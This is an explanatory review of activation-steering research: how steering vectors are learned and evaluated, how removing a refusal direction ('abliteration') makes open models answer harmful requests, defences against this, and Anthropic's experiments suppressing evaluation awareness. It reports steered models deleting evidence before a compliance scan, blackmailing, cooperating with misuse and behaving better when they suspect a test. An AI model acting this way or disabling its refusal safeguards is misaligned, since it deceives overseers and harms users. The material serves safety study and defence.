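Llama's chat format ends every prompt with the same four tokens: a marker that opens a header, the word "assistant", a marker that closes the header, and a line break. The *Science* paper took its activations from the closing marker. Davarmanesh and colleagues learned vectors from each of the four tokens, with the same data and RFM algorithm, and used them to steer Llama-3.1-8B. The last row gives the results of their method, which chooses a token separately at each layer.

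| Token | Fears | Places | Personas | Experts | Moods | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening marker | 74.5% | 76.7% | 46.4% | 36.3% | 72.5% | 61.3% |
| "assistant" | 9.3% | 6.7% | 24.7% | 13.5% | 78.8% | 26.6% |
| Closing marker | 10.3% | 20.0% | 62.5% | 54.7% | 99.0% | 49.3% |
| Line break | 12.1% | 23.3% | 33.4% | 33.9% | 96.9% | 39.9% |
| Chosen by attention | 72.7% | 77.9% | 62.7% | 78.6% | 99.0% | 78.2% |

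Vectors taken at the opening marker steer Llama-3.1-8B towards fears about three-quarters of the time. A researcher who used only the closing marker, two tokens later in the same prompts, would conclude that the model can hardly be steered towards fears. But the closing marker works much better than the opening marker for moods and experts.

Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers, so there are 4³² ways to choose one of the four tokens at each layer, too many to test. Davarmanesh and colleagues instead chose tokens by their attention to the prefix. In attention, each token has weights on itself and the earlier tokens that sum to 1, and it receives more information from the tokens with more weight. A token with a lot of weight on the prefix should therefore contain a lot of information about the concept. At each layer, the method adds up each of the four tokens' weights on the prefix and picks the token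 with the highest total on any training prompt.

This raised the average from 49.3% to 78.2%. Much of the gain doesn't require attention. Using the opening marker for everything gives 61.3%, and using the best single token for each class, chosen after seeing the results, gives 73.5%. The remaining 4.7 points come mostly from the experts class, where choosing a token layer by layer beats every fixed token by at least 24 points.

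The choice of token also mattered more than most choices of fitting method. With tokens chosen by attention, difference in means rose from 42.1% to 74.4%, within four points of RFM. Principal components, which had failed completely at translating code, reached 73.8%. Only linear regression stayed far behind, at 50.8%. Earlier rankings of these methods may therefore partly reflect which tokens researchers used.

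The new method is also sensitive to its settings. Choosing the token with the highest average attention over all prompts, instead of the highest on any one prompt, lowered the RFM score for places from 77.9% to 52.7%.

### Labels that reflect how strongly the prefix registers

The second change is to the labels. Normally, every prompt with the prefix is labelled 1 and every prompt without it is labelled 0. But a prefix doesn't affect all prompts equally. Davarmanesh and colleagues give the example of telling a model to play someone afraid of snakes. This should greatly affect its answer to "What is your greatest fear?" but may not affect its answer to "What color is the sky?" Labelling both prompts 1 treats the fear of snakes as equally present in both, even though the activations for the second may barely contain it.

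Their soft labels replace the 1 with a measured quantity:

label at a layer = the chosen token's total attention to the prefix, or 0 if there is no prefix

If the token's weight on the prefix is 0.6 in one prompt and 0.1 in another, those weights are the labels. The algorithm then searches for a direction along which activations change in proportion to the prefix's apparent influence.

With soft labels, the average for Llama-3.1-8B rose from 78.2% to 94.8%. Fears rose from 72.7% to 91.5% and personas from 62.7% to 93.6%, while moods fell from 99.0% to 96.9%. Linear regression gained more, from 50.8% to 83.5%. The standard forms of difference in means and principal components can't use soft labels.

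Both changes require a prefix, so they don't directly apply to contrasts such as facts about the two Newtons, where no single phrase activates the concept.

### Which layers should be steered?

The third part of the method ranks layers. For each layer, the researchers shuffle the chosen token's attention weights 500 times and check whether its real attention to the prefix is higher than nearly all the shuffled values. A layer ranks higher the more often this happens across prompts and attention heads (the parallel units that make up attention).

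In tests on 25 concepts, steering the highest-ranked layers worked much better than steering the same number of lowest-ranked ones, so the ranking picks out useful layers. But for Llama-3.1-8B, steering all the layers worked best, so the choice of layers contributed nothing to the 94.8%, which comes from the tokens and the labels. For Llama-3.3-70B, steering about 70 of the 80 layers worked best, and steering about half did comparably well.

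### What a model judge can miss

Keeping the best answer from several strengths gives a model several chances to pass. The soft-label vectors for Llama-3.1-8B had ten strengths and the others had six, so they had more chances to pass. If a judge wrongly accepted 5% of irrelevant answers, independently at each strength, a vector that did nothing would pass about 26% of the questions with six strengths and about 40% with ten.

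Davarmanesh and colleagues checked for this by giving both kinds of label the same wider range of strengths. The average for ordinary labels stayed at 78%, so the extra strengths don't explain the gain. But the score for places with ordinary labels fell from 78% to 73%. The wider range included all the original strengths, so it couldn't by itself have lowered the maximum score. The model's answers or the judge's marks must therefore vary enough between runs to move a class average by about five points.

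A judge that checks for the concept may also accept an answer that is wrong or confused. Llama-3.3-70B, steered towards a theoretical computer scientist, produced the question "What's the NP-completeness of the halting problem?" The question sounds expert, but the halting problem can't be NP-complete because no algorithm solves it. Llama-3.1-8B, steered towards the city of Columbus, wrote that it wanted to be an explorer "discovering Columbus' hidden routes", which confuses the city with the navigator. Some answers just name the concept, as when the 70B model, steered to be defensive, wrote that it wasn't "trying to be all defensive or anything".

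The 20-word limit also hides failures that appear only in longer answers, such as a model starting to repeat itself after a paragraph. *Mind the Coherence Gap* steered two Llama models with a commercial tool, Auto Steer, and scored behaviour and coherence separately. Steering on its own lowered coherence by about 0.6 points and still fell short on the target behaviour.

*When is Your LLM Steerable?* applied a stricter standard to 1.4 million answers covering 150 concepts. An answer succeeded only if it showed the concept and coherently addressed the prompt. The study excluded any pair of prompt and concept for which the unsteered model already succeeded, such as a request to summarise an academic paper paired with a formal tone. GPT-5-nano judged the answers, and its ratings agreed well with those of human raters on a sample of 600, scoring 0.83 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect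 agreement.

Success averaged 11–23%, depending on the model and method. This is compatible with the 94.8%, because the average includes strengths that were too weak or too strong, while the 512-concept test counts only the best strength for each question. The three models were also smaller, at 1.7 to 3 billion parameters. Anyone who deploys a steered model has to fix a strength before seeing the answers, so the 512-concept results are closer to an upper limit than to what a user would get.

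Steering succeeded 7–15% of the time for formatting concepts, such as using emojis or writing in capitals, and 13–27% of the time for personas, topics and other broad concepts. The 512-concept test contains only fears, moods, places, experts and personas, so its scores may not apply to formatting concepts.

### Are larger models more steerable?

With better tokens and labels, Llama-3.1-8B outscored both 70-billion-parameter models that Davarmanesh and colleagues tested. With the *Science* paper's choice of token, it scored 49.3%, which would make it look much harder to steer than a large model.

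| Model | Ordinary labels | Soft labels | Soft labels, three times the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 78.2% | 94.8% | not reported |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 83.0% | 72.5% | 84.3% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 74.7% | 83.0% | 85.9% |

These results don't support the claim about newer models either. Llama-3.3-70B, the newer of the two large models, scores below Llama-3.1-70B with ordinary labels but above it with soft ones. Soft labels made Llama-3.1-70B worse until the researchers tripled the training data.

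These numbers also don't show that small models are more steerable. The 70B models with ordinary labels were tested at only six strengths, all between 0.40 and 0.45, and a wider range might have raised their scores. But the results do give reason to doubt that a low score means a model is hard to steer. The *Science* paper's finding may still hold for a fixed recipe. Perhaps larger models spread information about a concept over more tokens, so a poor choice of token matters less. To compare the models themselves, researchers would have to tune the tokens, labels and strengths separately for each one.

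In *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?*, Robertson, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested 20 concepts on three models with 2, 27 and 70 billion parameters. They concluded that a useful vector often exists, but that finding the right layer and strength can take many trials. Testing every concept at the same layer can therefore make it seem that a concept has no useful vector when one exists.

To shorten the search, they compare the activation differences from many contrasting prompts at each layer before steering. A layer is promising if its differences point in similar directions. Searching only the 15 most promising layers cut the average number of trials needed to get within 5% of the best result from 13.7 to 8.2, but noticeably hurt steering in 8 of the 60 combinations of model and concept. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) likewise found, across several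 model families, that simple measures of the separation between the two sets of activations predict how well the vector will steer.

Some concepts remained hard to steer even after a thorough search. Robertson and colleagues found that for these concepts, differently worded prompts often gave similar directions for the same question, but the direction changed from one question to the next. A single vector is then a compromise between these directions, however well it is tuned. The more a concept's direction changed, the lower its best score tended to be (correlation −0.46).

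Better evidence on size comes from *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026), which used Pythia, a family of older models that the research group EleutherAI trained on the same data at different sizes. The study counted a group of concepts as steerable if a measure taken from the model's activations passed a threshold. This measure closely tracked the effect of steering. The count rose from 5 of 23 groups at 160 million parameters to 9 at 2.8 billion, and was still 9 at 6.9 billion. The average effect of steering grew about 3.4-fold over the whole range and also levelled off. Size seems to help very small models, but these results give no reason to expect the same gain between 8 and 70 billion parameters.

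Larger models might instead make it easier to reuse one direction across situations. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) examined whether models' written reasoning acknowledges hints about the answer, using a separate vector for each of four kinds of hint. In Gemma-3 12B, three of the four vectors pointed in similar directions, while the vectors in smaller models did not consistently align. Gemma-3 12B was the only model of its size in the study, so something other than size could explain the difference.

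### Vectors that work in new contexts

The 512-concept test uses vectors learned from statements and tests them on questions, so they have to generalise to some extent. But all the training prompts for a concept share one template, and a vector that works with one style of prompt can fail with another. Karlekar, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Do You CARE to Generalize?*, distinguish two causes of such failures. The vector may reflect something that merely accompanied the concept in the training data, or the model may represent the concept differently in different contexts.

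Their method, CARE, addresses both by splitting the vector into two parts at right angles:

vector for a context = shared direction + correction for that context

It learns the parts together from training prompts labelled by concept and context. A researcher who doesn't know a new prompt's context can use the shared direction alone.

To test CARE, Karlekar and colleagues built misleading training sets. In one, 95% of the harmful requests were disguised, for example as role-play, and 95% of the harmless ones were direct. They then reversed the pattern. On Gemma-2B, difference in means fell from 94.7% to 44.0% accuracy at detecting harmful requests, while CARE's shared direction fell from 91.0% to 81.5%. In a similar test on whether a sentence's subject was singular or plural, difference in means scored 6% after the reversal, because it had learned to recognise the type of sentence and almost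 nothing about grammatical number.

The steering results were closer. A CARE vector changed the model's preferred continuation most in 19 of 30 combinations of task, model, layer and test data, and a difference-in-means vector did so in the other 11. Some of those 11 came from the grammar test, where the difference-in-means vector was nearly useless for detecting plural subjects in GPT-2 but better than CARE's at making the model switch between singular and plural verbs. A vector's accuracy at detecting a concept is therefore an unreliable guide to how well it will steer.

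CARE's shared direction also worked on data from a source not used in training. On 400 prompts from the WildGuard safety benchmark, it identified harmful requests with 79.7% accuracy on Gemma-2B, compared with 66.5% for the best alternative. Karlekar and colleagues tested only three concepts, on models of at most about 7 billion parameters, so it is unclear whether the same split would help with hundreds of concepts or in much larger models.

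## What does steering reveal about refusal training?

In many open-weight models, refusal of harmful requests depends heavily on a small part of activation space. Weakening that part makes the model answer requests it would otherwise refuse. This suggests that refusal training often leaves harmful knowledge in place and teaches the model when to withhold it.

### One direction in 13 models

In 2024, Arditi and colleagues studied 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. Removing the direction of a single difference-in-means vector made each model answer harmful requests, and adding the vector made it refuse harmless ones. Removal alone would have been weaker evidence, since many kinds of damage could stop a model from refusing, but damage is much less likely to make it refuse a harmless request.

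*The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues, 2025) reports that removing the refusal direction had little effect on most benchmarks, but lowered scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. Some of that drop came from estimating the direction by difference in means. When Wollschläger and colleagues instead trained a direction by gradient descent, with a penalty for changing answers to harmless requests, the drop shrank by 40% on average. Qwen2.5-14B's score fell from 70.8 to 67.9 with the trained direction, compared with 63.3 with difference in means.

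Anyone with a model's weights can also make the removal permanent by editing them so that the layers' outputs have no component along the refusal direction. Practitioners call this abliteration. It produces an ordinary model file, so users get a model that rarely refuses without having to steer it.

### Anti-refusal in newer models

The February 2026 *Science* paper steered models towards a concept called "anti-refusal". MIT News reports that a steered model gave instructions for robbing a bank. UC San Diego reports that a steered model gave instructions for using cocaine and produced Social Security numbers. Davarmanesh and colleagues later showed that their attention-based vectors also work against refusal.

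These are individual examples. *Breaking Bad* (Agarwal, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) measured success rates on eight open-weight models, using the RFM method from the *Science* paper and the principal-component method of Zou and colleagues. xAI's Grok-4 helped write 100 harmful requests and sorted the answers into refusals, gibberish, harmless redirections and compliance. The table shows the share of answers that complied.

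| Model | RFM | Principal components |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 86% | 57% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 91% | 83% |
| GPT-oss-20B | 94% | 76% |
| GPT-oss-120B | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 2% | 59% |
| Qwen3-32B | 57% | 82% |
| Phi-4 3.8B | 1% | 67% |
| Phi-4 14B | 55% | 0% |

Seven of the eight models complied with more than half of the requests when steered with the more effective method for each model. A low score under one method is weak evidence of a model's safety, because both Phi-4 models resisted one method almost completely but complied under the other. GPT-oss-120B resisted both. It mostly refused at lower steering strengths and produced gibberish at higher ones, and the search found no useful strength in between. Resistance to both methods is better evidence of robustness, although a vector learned in another way might still succeed.

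### Vectors trained on one example

*Do safety-relevant LLM steering vectors optimized on a single example generalize?* trained each vector by gradient descent on one request and tested it on HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests with a classifier that judges the answers. On Gemma-2-2B, the best of 24 vectors made the model give harmful answers to 96.9% of the requests. Only three of the 24 exceeded 70%, so the result depended heavily on the training example. On Llama-3.1-8B, the researchers trained just one vector, tuned it on a handful of other requests and reached 93.1%.

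Starting the model's answers with compliant opening words, without steering, succeeded for only 30.0% of the requests, so the vector did more than make a particular opening likely. Random disturbance doesn't explain the result either, although *Rogue Scalpel* found that even random vectors make models comply with some harmful requests.

The one-example results are strong evidence that refusal training leaves the model's knowledge in place. The vector is the same for every request and was trained on only one, so it can't contain the details of hundreds of answers on other subjects. Whatever the model gets right in those answers must come from its own parameters.

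Vectors trained on different examples pointed in very different directions. Yet the training loss did not rise along the straight line between two vectors, so mixtures of them worked as well as the originals. This suggests that a region of directions suppresses refusal.

### Several directions, one effect

Wollschläger and colleagues searched for such regions directly. They trained sets of vectors b₁ to bₙ at right angles to each other so that every mixture

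λ₁b₁ + … + λₙbₙ, with no λ below zero

would control refusal. The mixtures form a cone, and the researchers found cones of up to five dimensions.

Even when two directions are at right angles, removing one can change the activation's component along the other in later layers. Wollschläger and colleagues therefore also looked for directions that stay unaffected in every layer when the others are removed. They found several, which suggests that the models have more than one mechanism for refusing.

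*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 types of refusal in three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. These included refusals of harmful requests, requests with missing information, requests beyond the model's abilities and questions that treat the model as a human. The refusal vectors for different types typically had cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6, so they were related but clearly distinct.

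Adding any of the vectors had much the same effect on refusal rates. On Gemma-2-9B, each one made the model refuse at least 92% of the prompts it should refuse and at least 93% of those it should answer. The style of refusal varied by vector. The vector for questions that treat the model as human produced answers stressing that it isn't human, while the vector for incomplete requests produced short expressions of confusion.

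Removal gave a different picture. The table shows how many previously refused prompts, across all the types, the models answered after each removal.

| Source of the removed vector | Qwen-7B | Llama-3-8B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| General safety refusals | 12.5% | 14.1% | 1.8% |
| Refusals about crime | 48.3% | 39.1% | 14.1% |
| Mistaken refusals of harmless requests | 73.5% | 32.9% | 4.0% |
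| All 11 types mixed | 87.1% | 69.5% | 81.1% |

Removing the mixed vector, a single direction, eliminated most refusals, which can be consistent with the 11 vectors being distinct. Suppose each vector is the sum of a part shared by all the types and a part specific to its own type, and that all these parts are equally long and at right angles to each other. Any two vectors then have a cosine similarity of 0.5, in the middle of the measured range. Removing one of them eliminates only half of the shared part, measured by squared length. Averaging all 11 keeps the shared part whole and shrinks the specific parts, so removing the average eliminates 92% of the shared part.

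Joad and colleagues found that some sparse autoencoder features were active across many types of refusal, while others were specific to one or a few, which supports the idea of a shared part. But removing the general safety direction made safety refusals collapse on a smaller test set, which is hard to reconcile with the table, where it affected few prompts.

The shared part may exist before refusal training. Joad and colleagues cite a 2024 study which found that models already refused many requests before developers turned them into assistants, and that refusal directions carried over between the original and assistant versions. Refusal training may therefore strengthen an existing mechanism.

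### Recognising harm without refusing

A steered model might answer a harmful request because it no longer represents the request as harmful, or it might still represent it as harmful and answer anyway. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) distinguished these by reading activations at the end of the user's request and at the end of the chat-template markers that follow it. The requests included harmful ones that the model accepted and harmless ones that it refused. Activations at the end of the request clustered by whether the request was harmful, while those at the end of the template clustered by whether the model would refuse.

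The researchers then learned a harmfulness vector from the end of the request and a refusal vector from the end of the template. To compare their effects, they asked the model whether a harmless request could cause harm, and had it answer "No" or "Certainly". Adding the harmfulness vector switched the answer to "Certainly", while the refusal vector generally left it at "No".

The effect of the harmfulness vector is convincing, because a vector that merely caused refusal should have pushed the model towards "No". The effect of the refusal vector is harder to interpret. "No" is the correct answer for a harmless request, but a refusal vector also makes that word more likely, so the model might have answered "No" even if its assessment of the request had changed.

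Zhao and colleagues also found that the harm signal remained after fine-tuning a model to accept harmful instructions. The model's activations for the instructions it now accepted still clustered with those for other harmful instructions. A detector using this signal in Qwen2 correctly classified 75% of jailbreak prompts that used persuasion, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate safety model.

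This division of labour doesn't hold for every model. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) examined four models and found that refusal depended on recognised harm in OLMo and GPT-oss, though the evidence for GPT-oss was only correlational. In a third model, refusal depended on moral content more broadly, and the results for the fourth were unclear.

Jailbreak prompts interfere with the harm and refusal signals in different ways. *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured both signals in Llama-3.1-8B during three kinds of successful attack. DAN, which asks the model to play a character, suppressed the refusal signal but left the harm signal intact. CodeAttack, which disguises the request as programming, suppressed both. PAIR, which rewrites the request, suppressed the harm signal while the refusal signal stayed active.

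Under PAIR, the model complied even though its refusal direction was active, which doesn't fit the idea that refusal is a simple switch. Chua and colleagues also found that the harm signal reappeared once the model was writing its answer, strongly for DAN and PAIR and more weakly for CodeAttack, but by then it was too late to stop the answer.

Models that reason in writing before they answer can store a decision to refuse in that reasoning as well as in their activations. In *Beyond a Single Direction*, Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026) steered DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B against refusal. When they kept the model's original reasoning in place, steering reversed 39% of refusals. Deleting the reasoning raised this to 70%, and letting the model write new reasoning while steered raised it to 94%. With the new reasoning in place, 48% of the effect remained after they stopped steering. Written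 reasoning can therefore protect a refusal from steering, but it can also preserve the effects of steering.

### Is the harmful output accurate?

An answer that would be dangerous if true may be false. UC San Diego says it is unclear whether the Social Security numbers were real. Beaglehole and colleagues noted in the February 2025 version of their paper that the numbers shown there were valid according to online verification services.

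Checking only the format of a Social Security number may reveal little. These numbers never start with 000, 666 or 9, and neither the middle two digits nor the last four can all be zero. About 89% of random nine-digit numbers satisfy these rules, so a format check would accept most invented numbers. It also cannot show whether a model memorised a number from its training data.

The published success rates have a similar limitation, because the judges look for compliance and harmfulness but don't test whether the instructions work. In Agarwal and colleagues' audit, one answer that the judge counted as compliance only restated the crime as a list of steps. Simple scoring methods can also be wrong about whether the model refused. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (2026) cites a comparison of how well different methods agree with human labels, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect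 agreement. Searching for stock refusal phrases scored 0.37, the safety classifier WildGuard 0.61 and fine-tuned model judges about 0.81.

The evidence that steering removes refusal is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it gives people dangerous capabilities. To measure those capabilities, researchers would need to have experts check the answers, or compare them with what the same model gets right on technical questions it doesn't refuse.

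### Who could use the attack?

Outsiders can steer only open-weight models, but they don't all need the skill to do it, because once somebody has published an abliterated copy, others can use it like any other model. With a closed model, the risk comes from insiders and from anyone who steals the weights. The *Science* authors also regard the method as a tool for defenders, and Radhakrishnan told MIT News that it can quickly find and reduce vulnerabilities.

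Steering results are more relevant to closed models if they predict which models ordinary prompts can break. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025) tested whether several attacks that alter a model internally can predict this. The success of attacks on activations, which most resemble steering, correlated with the success of jailbreak prompts, as did the effects of deleting some parameters or fine-tuning on harmless data. Results from the internal attacks also helped predict the results of private prompt attacks from the UK AI Security Institute, and adding them to a statistical model improved its estimates of how well the most successful prompts would work.

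These correlations can help evaluators choose which models to test more closely, but they don't show that every weakness found by steering can also be exploited with a prompt. PAIR succeeded while the refusal direction was active, so a model that resisted removal of that direction could still be vulnerable to PAIR.

### Training refusal to survive an attack

If refusal fails because it relies on one direction, developers can try to make it rely on several. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) does this in rounds. In each round, the researchers find the direction the model currently uses to refuse and add it to a list. They then train the model to refuse with every listed direction removed from its activations, so it has to learn another way to refuse. If an attacker removes one direction, the others should still produce refusals, although an attacker who identified all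 of them could remove them together.

Simpler versions of this idea have made models much harder to attack. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* cites a method that cut the success rate of attacks on Llama-3-8B from 53% to 10% by removing the refusal direction during training. Another method removes the direction at random during training and teaches the model to rebuild its refusal, which reduced attack success by about 95%.

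*An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks* (2025) trains models on longer refusals, which spread the refusal signal over many tokens. Abliteration lowered the refusal rates of ordinary models by 70 to 80 percentage points, but models with the extra training still refused more than 90% of the time. Before any attack, the training lowered their scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, by 0.5–1.3%. After abliteration, they lost more general ability than ordinary models did, and none remained perfectly coherent. This damage might be a further obstacle for an attacker, but it could also account for some of the measured resistance.

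Another defence makes the refusal direction harder to find. Truong (2026), in *Abliteration Mitigation via Refusal Aliases*, edits a model's weights so that random substitutes replace the activations that trigger refusal, then adjusts the parts of the model that read those activations to preserve its behaviour. After abliteration, the refusal score was 2.2 points higher than without the defence on Llama-3-8B and 14.7 points higher on Gemma-2-9B. However, the rate of harmful output on Gemma stayed about the same despite the extra refusals.

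Chua and colleagues aim their defence at prompts. They train the model so that harmful requests activate both the harm direction and the refusal direction. The penalty for a harmful request is

max(0, m − harm cosine) + max(0, m − refusal cosine)

where each cosine measures how closely an activation points in the given direction and m is the required minimum. If m were 0.5 and a role-play prompt gave a harm cosine of 0.6 and a refusal cosine of 0.1, the penalty would be 0 + 0.4, and training would strengthen only the refusal signal. A similar penalty applies to the start of the answer, to catch harm that the model recognises only while writing. Another keeps its behaviour on harmless requests close to the original.

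The training reduced attack success by a factor of 4.67 on Llama-3.1-8B and 4.75 on Qwen2.5-7B, averaged over four kinds of jailbreak. Chua and colleagues excluded attackers who can change the weights, so these results don't show whether the training also protects against steering or abliteration.

Defences may look stronger in their own tests than they would against a persistent attacker. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* cites an evaluation in which an attacker tried 96 versions of abliteration on Llama-3.1-8B and kept the best. The attack succeeded 79–98% of the time against the defended models and 99% against the undefended one. The defences tested were designed mainly to resist harmful fine-tuning, and the evaluation did not cover methods that train against removal of the refusal direction.

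## What have developers learned by steering their own models?

Since September 2025, Anthropic has published steering experiments on its closed models in several system cards, the reports that accompany new models. Most of these experiments examine whether a model behaves well in safety tests because it recognises them as tests. Others look for internal states that make a model more likely to take destructive actions while it works.

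### Why it matters if a model suspects a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's internal recognition that it is probably being tested. If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, safety tests will overstate how well it behaves in ordinary use. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) lists this as an important limitation of its own work. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model's outputs mentioned being tested so often that the results would not have been reliable.

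A model can behave differently when it recognises a test without planning to deceive anyone. Anthropic points out that recognising the test could simply remind the model of its ethical principles. *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models* (2025) steered several open models and found that the effect of test awareness varied between them. Making Qwen3 less aware of tests doubled the rate at which it carried out harmful tasks.

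A model can suspect that it is being tested without saying so. Besides reading the answers of Claude Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026, Anthropic used an activation verbaliser, which describes a model's activations in ordinary language. The verbaliser found signs of evaluation awareness in 7.6% of the model's turns in safety audits, and in most of these the model had not mentioned a test. In about 2,700 turns of real coding work inside the company, the figure was 0.3%. The gap might be smaller for real conversations with higher stakes, which look more like tests.

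Steering can test more directly whether a model behaves better because it recognises a safety test. Developers find a concept vector for evaluation awareness, subtract it while the model takes the test, and count the misaligned actions. If misaligned actions become more common, and subtracting unrelated vectors doesn't have the same effect, recognising the test was probably helping to prevent them. If they don't become more common, the result is reassuring only to the extent that the subtraction removed the model's suspicion that it was being tested.

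### Claude Sonnet 4.5

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025) describes a check that used 100 honeypots, invented scenarios that give a model a motive and an opportunity to misbehave. Without steering, Sonnet 4.5 said it suspected it was being tested in over 80% of the scenarios and misbehaved in none.

Anthropic then subtracted 14 vectors, one at a time, at every token. Four came from pairs of short prompts, such as one introducing a fictional scenario and one introducing a real one. The other ten were sparse autoencoder features. Four of these features had become more active on misalignment tests during training, including one for fake or suspicious content.

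Every vector made the model mention testing less often. Some also led to misaligned actions in up to 8–9% of the scenarios, though most vectors did so in 1–5% or none. Ten random features produced no misaligned actions. The random features are a fair control for the other ten features, which had the same length, but not for the four vectors from prompts, whose lengths Anthropic did not standardise.

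In one scenario, the model's employer had shared confidential techniques with students, and the model could delete the evidence before a compliance scan. Without steering, the model refused emphatically and did not mention a test. When Anthropic subtracted a vector that contrasted testing with ordinary conversation, the model worked through its routine tasks and then deleted the files, without any of the reasoning that usually precedes misbehaviour in such scenarios. Anthropic suggests that the steered model may have taken every action the scenario made available, or that steering may have weakened its reasoning.

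The results also depended on the test.

| Test | Mentioned a test, unsteered | Misaligned, unsteered | Misaligned, most effective vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypots | over 80% | 0% | 8–9% |
| Research sabotage | 100% | 0% | a few percent |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

Even when steered, Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved less than its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 4, did without steering. Sonnet 4 misbehaved about 11% of the time on the honeypots and over 40% of the time on research sabotage.

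Anthropic ran the same experiment on a version of Sonnet 4.5 from earlier in training. Steering increased that version's misbehaviour much more than the final version's, in some cases beyond Sonnet 4's rate. Anthropic concludes that later training improved the model's behaviour in ways that don't depend on recognising tests. Another possibility is that steering removed less of the final version's awareness of being tested. Almost every vector completely stopped the earlier version from mentioning tests, while the final version often still mentioned them.

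In longer conversations, the steered model went along more readily with harmful instructions and leading scenarios. For example, with the feature for fake or suspicious content suppressed, it trained a system on user data marked "DO NOT USE" and acknowledged that this violated the policy. It did not start pursuing misaligned goals of its own.

### Later Claude models

Anthropic repeated the experiment on later models with different vectors and controls. The table shows the results of automated behavioural audits, in which one AI model leads another through invented scenarios and a judge scores the transcripts for misaligned behaviour.

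| Model | Effect of suppressing evaluation awareness | Effect of control vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5 | Several vectors increased misaligned behaviour | Clearly weaker than the strongest vectors |
| Opus 4.5 | Modest increase | Similar, but weaker |
| Opus 4.6 | Moderate increase with one of four vectors | Much smaller |
| Mythos Preview, early version | Moderate increase with all three vectors | Small or not significant |

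For Opus 4.5, Anthropic steered only the middle layer, adding a vector a quarter as long as the average activation there. For the next two models it steered every layer, at a strength of 0.1 on a similar scale. Both were roughly the highest strengths that rarely produced garbled text. Changes at successive layers add up, so the lower number doesn't mean a weaker intervention.

With Opus 4.6, the only vector with a clear effect was again the one that contrasted testing with ordinary conversation. Anthropic found that subtracting it mainly made the model more cooperative with users who wanted to misuse it and with harmful system prompts (the standing instructions a business gives a model). Opus 4.6 may therefore be more willing to help with misuse in practice than in tests. But Anthropic also suggests that considering whether a request is a test may be part of how the model detects misuse,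 in which case it would be equally cautious with suspicious requests from real users. To decide between these explanations, developers would need to know how often the model treats real users' harmful requests as possible tests.

In separate tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime, Opus 4.6 almost never misbehaved, with or without steering. For the blackmail test, Anthropic checked whether steering had also removed the model's unspoken suspicion that it was being tested. It sampled 50 tokens from each transcript, used another tool to describe their activations in words, and counted the model as aware if any description mentioned an evaluation. Steering nearly eliminated spoken awareness and substantially reduced unspoken awareness, though unspoken awareness remained fairly common. The model may still have suspected a test, so its good behaviour under steering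 is weaker evidence than it first appears.

This measure could also overstate how much awareness remained, because one false positive among the 50 tokens is enough to count a transcript as showing awareness. If the tool wrongly detected awareness in 2% of tokens, independently, it would flag 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or 64%, of the transcripts in which the model had no awareness.

The steered Mythos Preview still misbehaved less in the audits than Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 did without steering. The largest increase was again in cooperation with misuse. Deception scores rose slightly, but no transcript scored above 4 out of 10.

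Anthropic also used steering to look for sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance on tests of dangerous capabilities. If Opus 4.5 or 4.6 had been hiding its knowledge of biology, suppressing evaluation awareness or refusal might have raised its scores on LAB-Bench, a test of practical biology knowledge. Neither kind of suppression had a significant effect on the scores.

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (June 2026) extends the method to grader awareness, a model's recognition that its work will be scored. Grader awareness increased during training and was lower in real use. Steering against it changed how Mythos 5 communicated in coding tasks.

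### Does steering itself cause the misbehaviour?

Steering can push a model's activations into states that ordinary text might never produce, so the misbehaviour might come from that disturbance rather than from a change in evaluation awareness. Steering with random vectors is meant to check for this, since they disturb the model without targeting evaluation awareness.

The random features in the Sonnet 4.5 honeypots supported Anthropic's interpretation, but the Opus 4.5 results were less clear. In the audits, random features also increased misaligned behaviour, though by less, and Anthropic attributes part of the effect to steering itself. In tests of deception and sycophancy, random vectors sometimes changed the scores as much as the evaluation vectors did, and some evaluation vectors improved the model's behaviour. The blackmail test was clearer, because some evaluation vectors slightly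 increased blackmail and random features didn't.

For Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, Anthropic switched to control vectors made from pairs of unrelated sentences, such as a train arriving and a train leaving. A team at UK AISI tried this kind of control in blackmail scenarios on GLM-5, an open-weight model from February 2026. *UK AISI Team Finds Control Steering Vectors Skew GLM-5 Alignment Tests*, Smith's AI-generated summary of the work, reports that a vector for whether someone put a book on the top or bottom shelf changed the blackmail rate about as much as a vector for evaluation awareness.

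Steering towards the bottom shelf typically led to blackmail, while steering towards the top shelf led the model to say that it was being tested and to refrain from blackmail. If steering had only caused general damage to the model, both directions should have had similar effects. The opposite effects suggest that the bookshelf vector happened to overlap with a direction that affects evaluation awareness or blackmail. If so, it was a poor control, but an evaluation vector could equally overlap with directions that affect alignment for unrelated reasons. The UK AISI team still thinks that Anthropic's experiments probably reveal real changes in behaviour during tests, but it wants more evidence.

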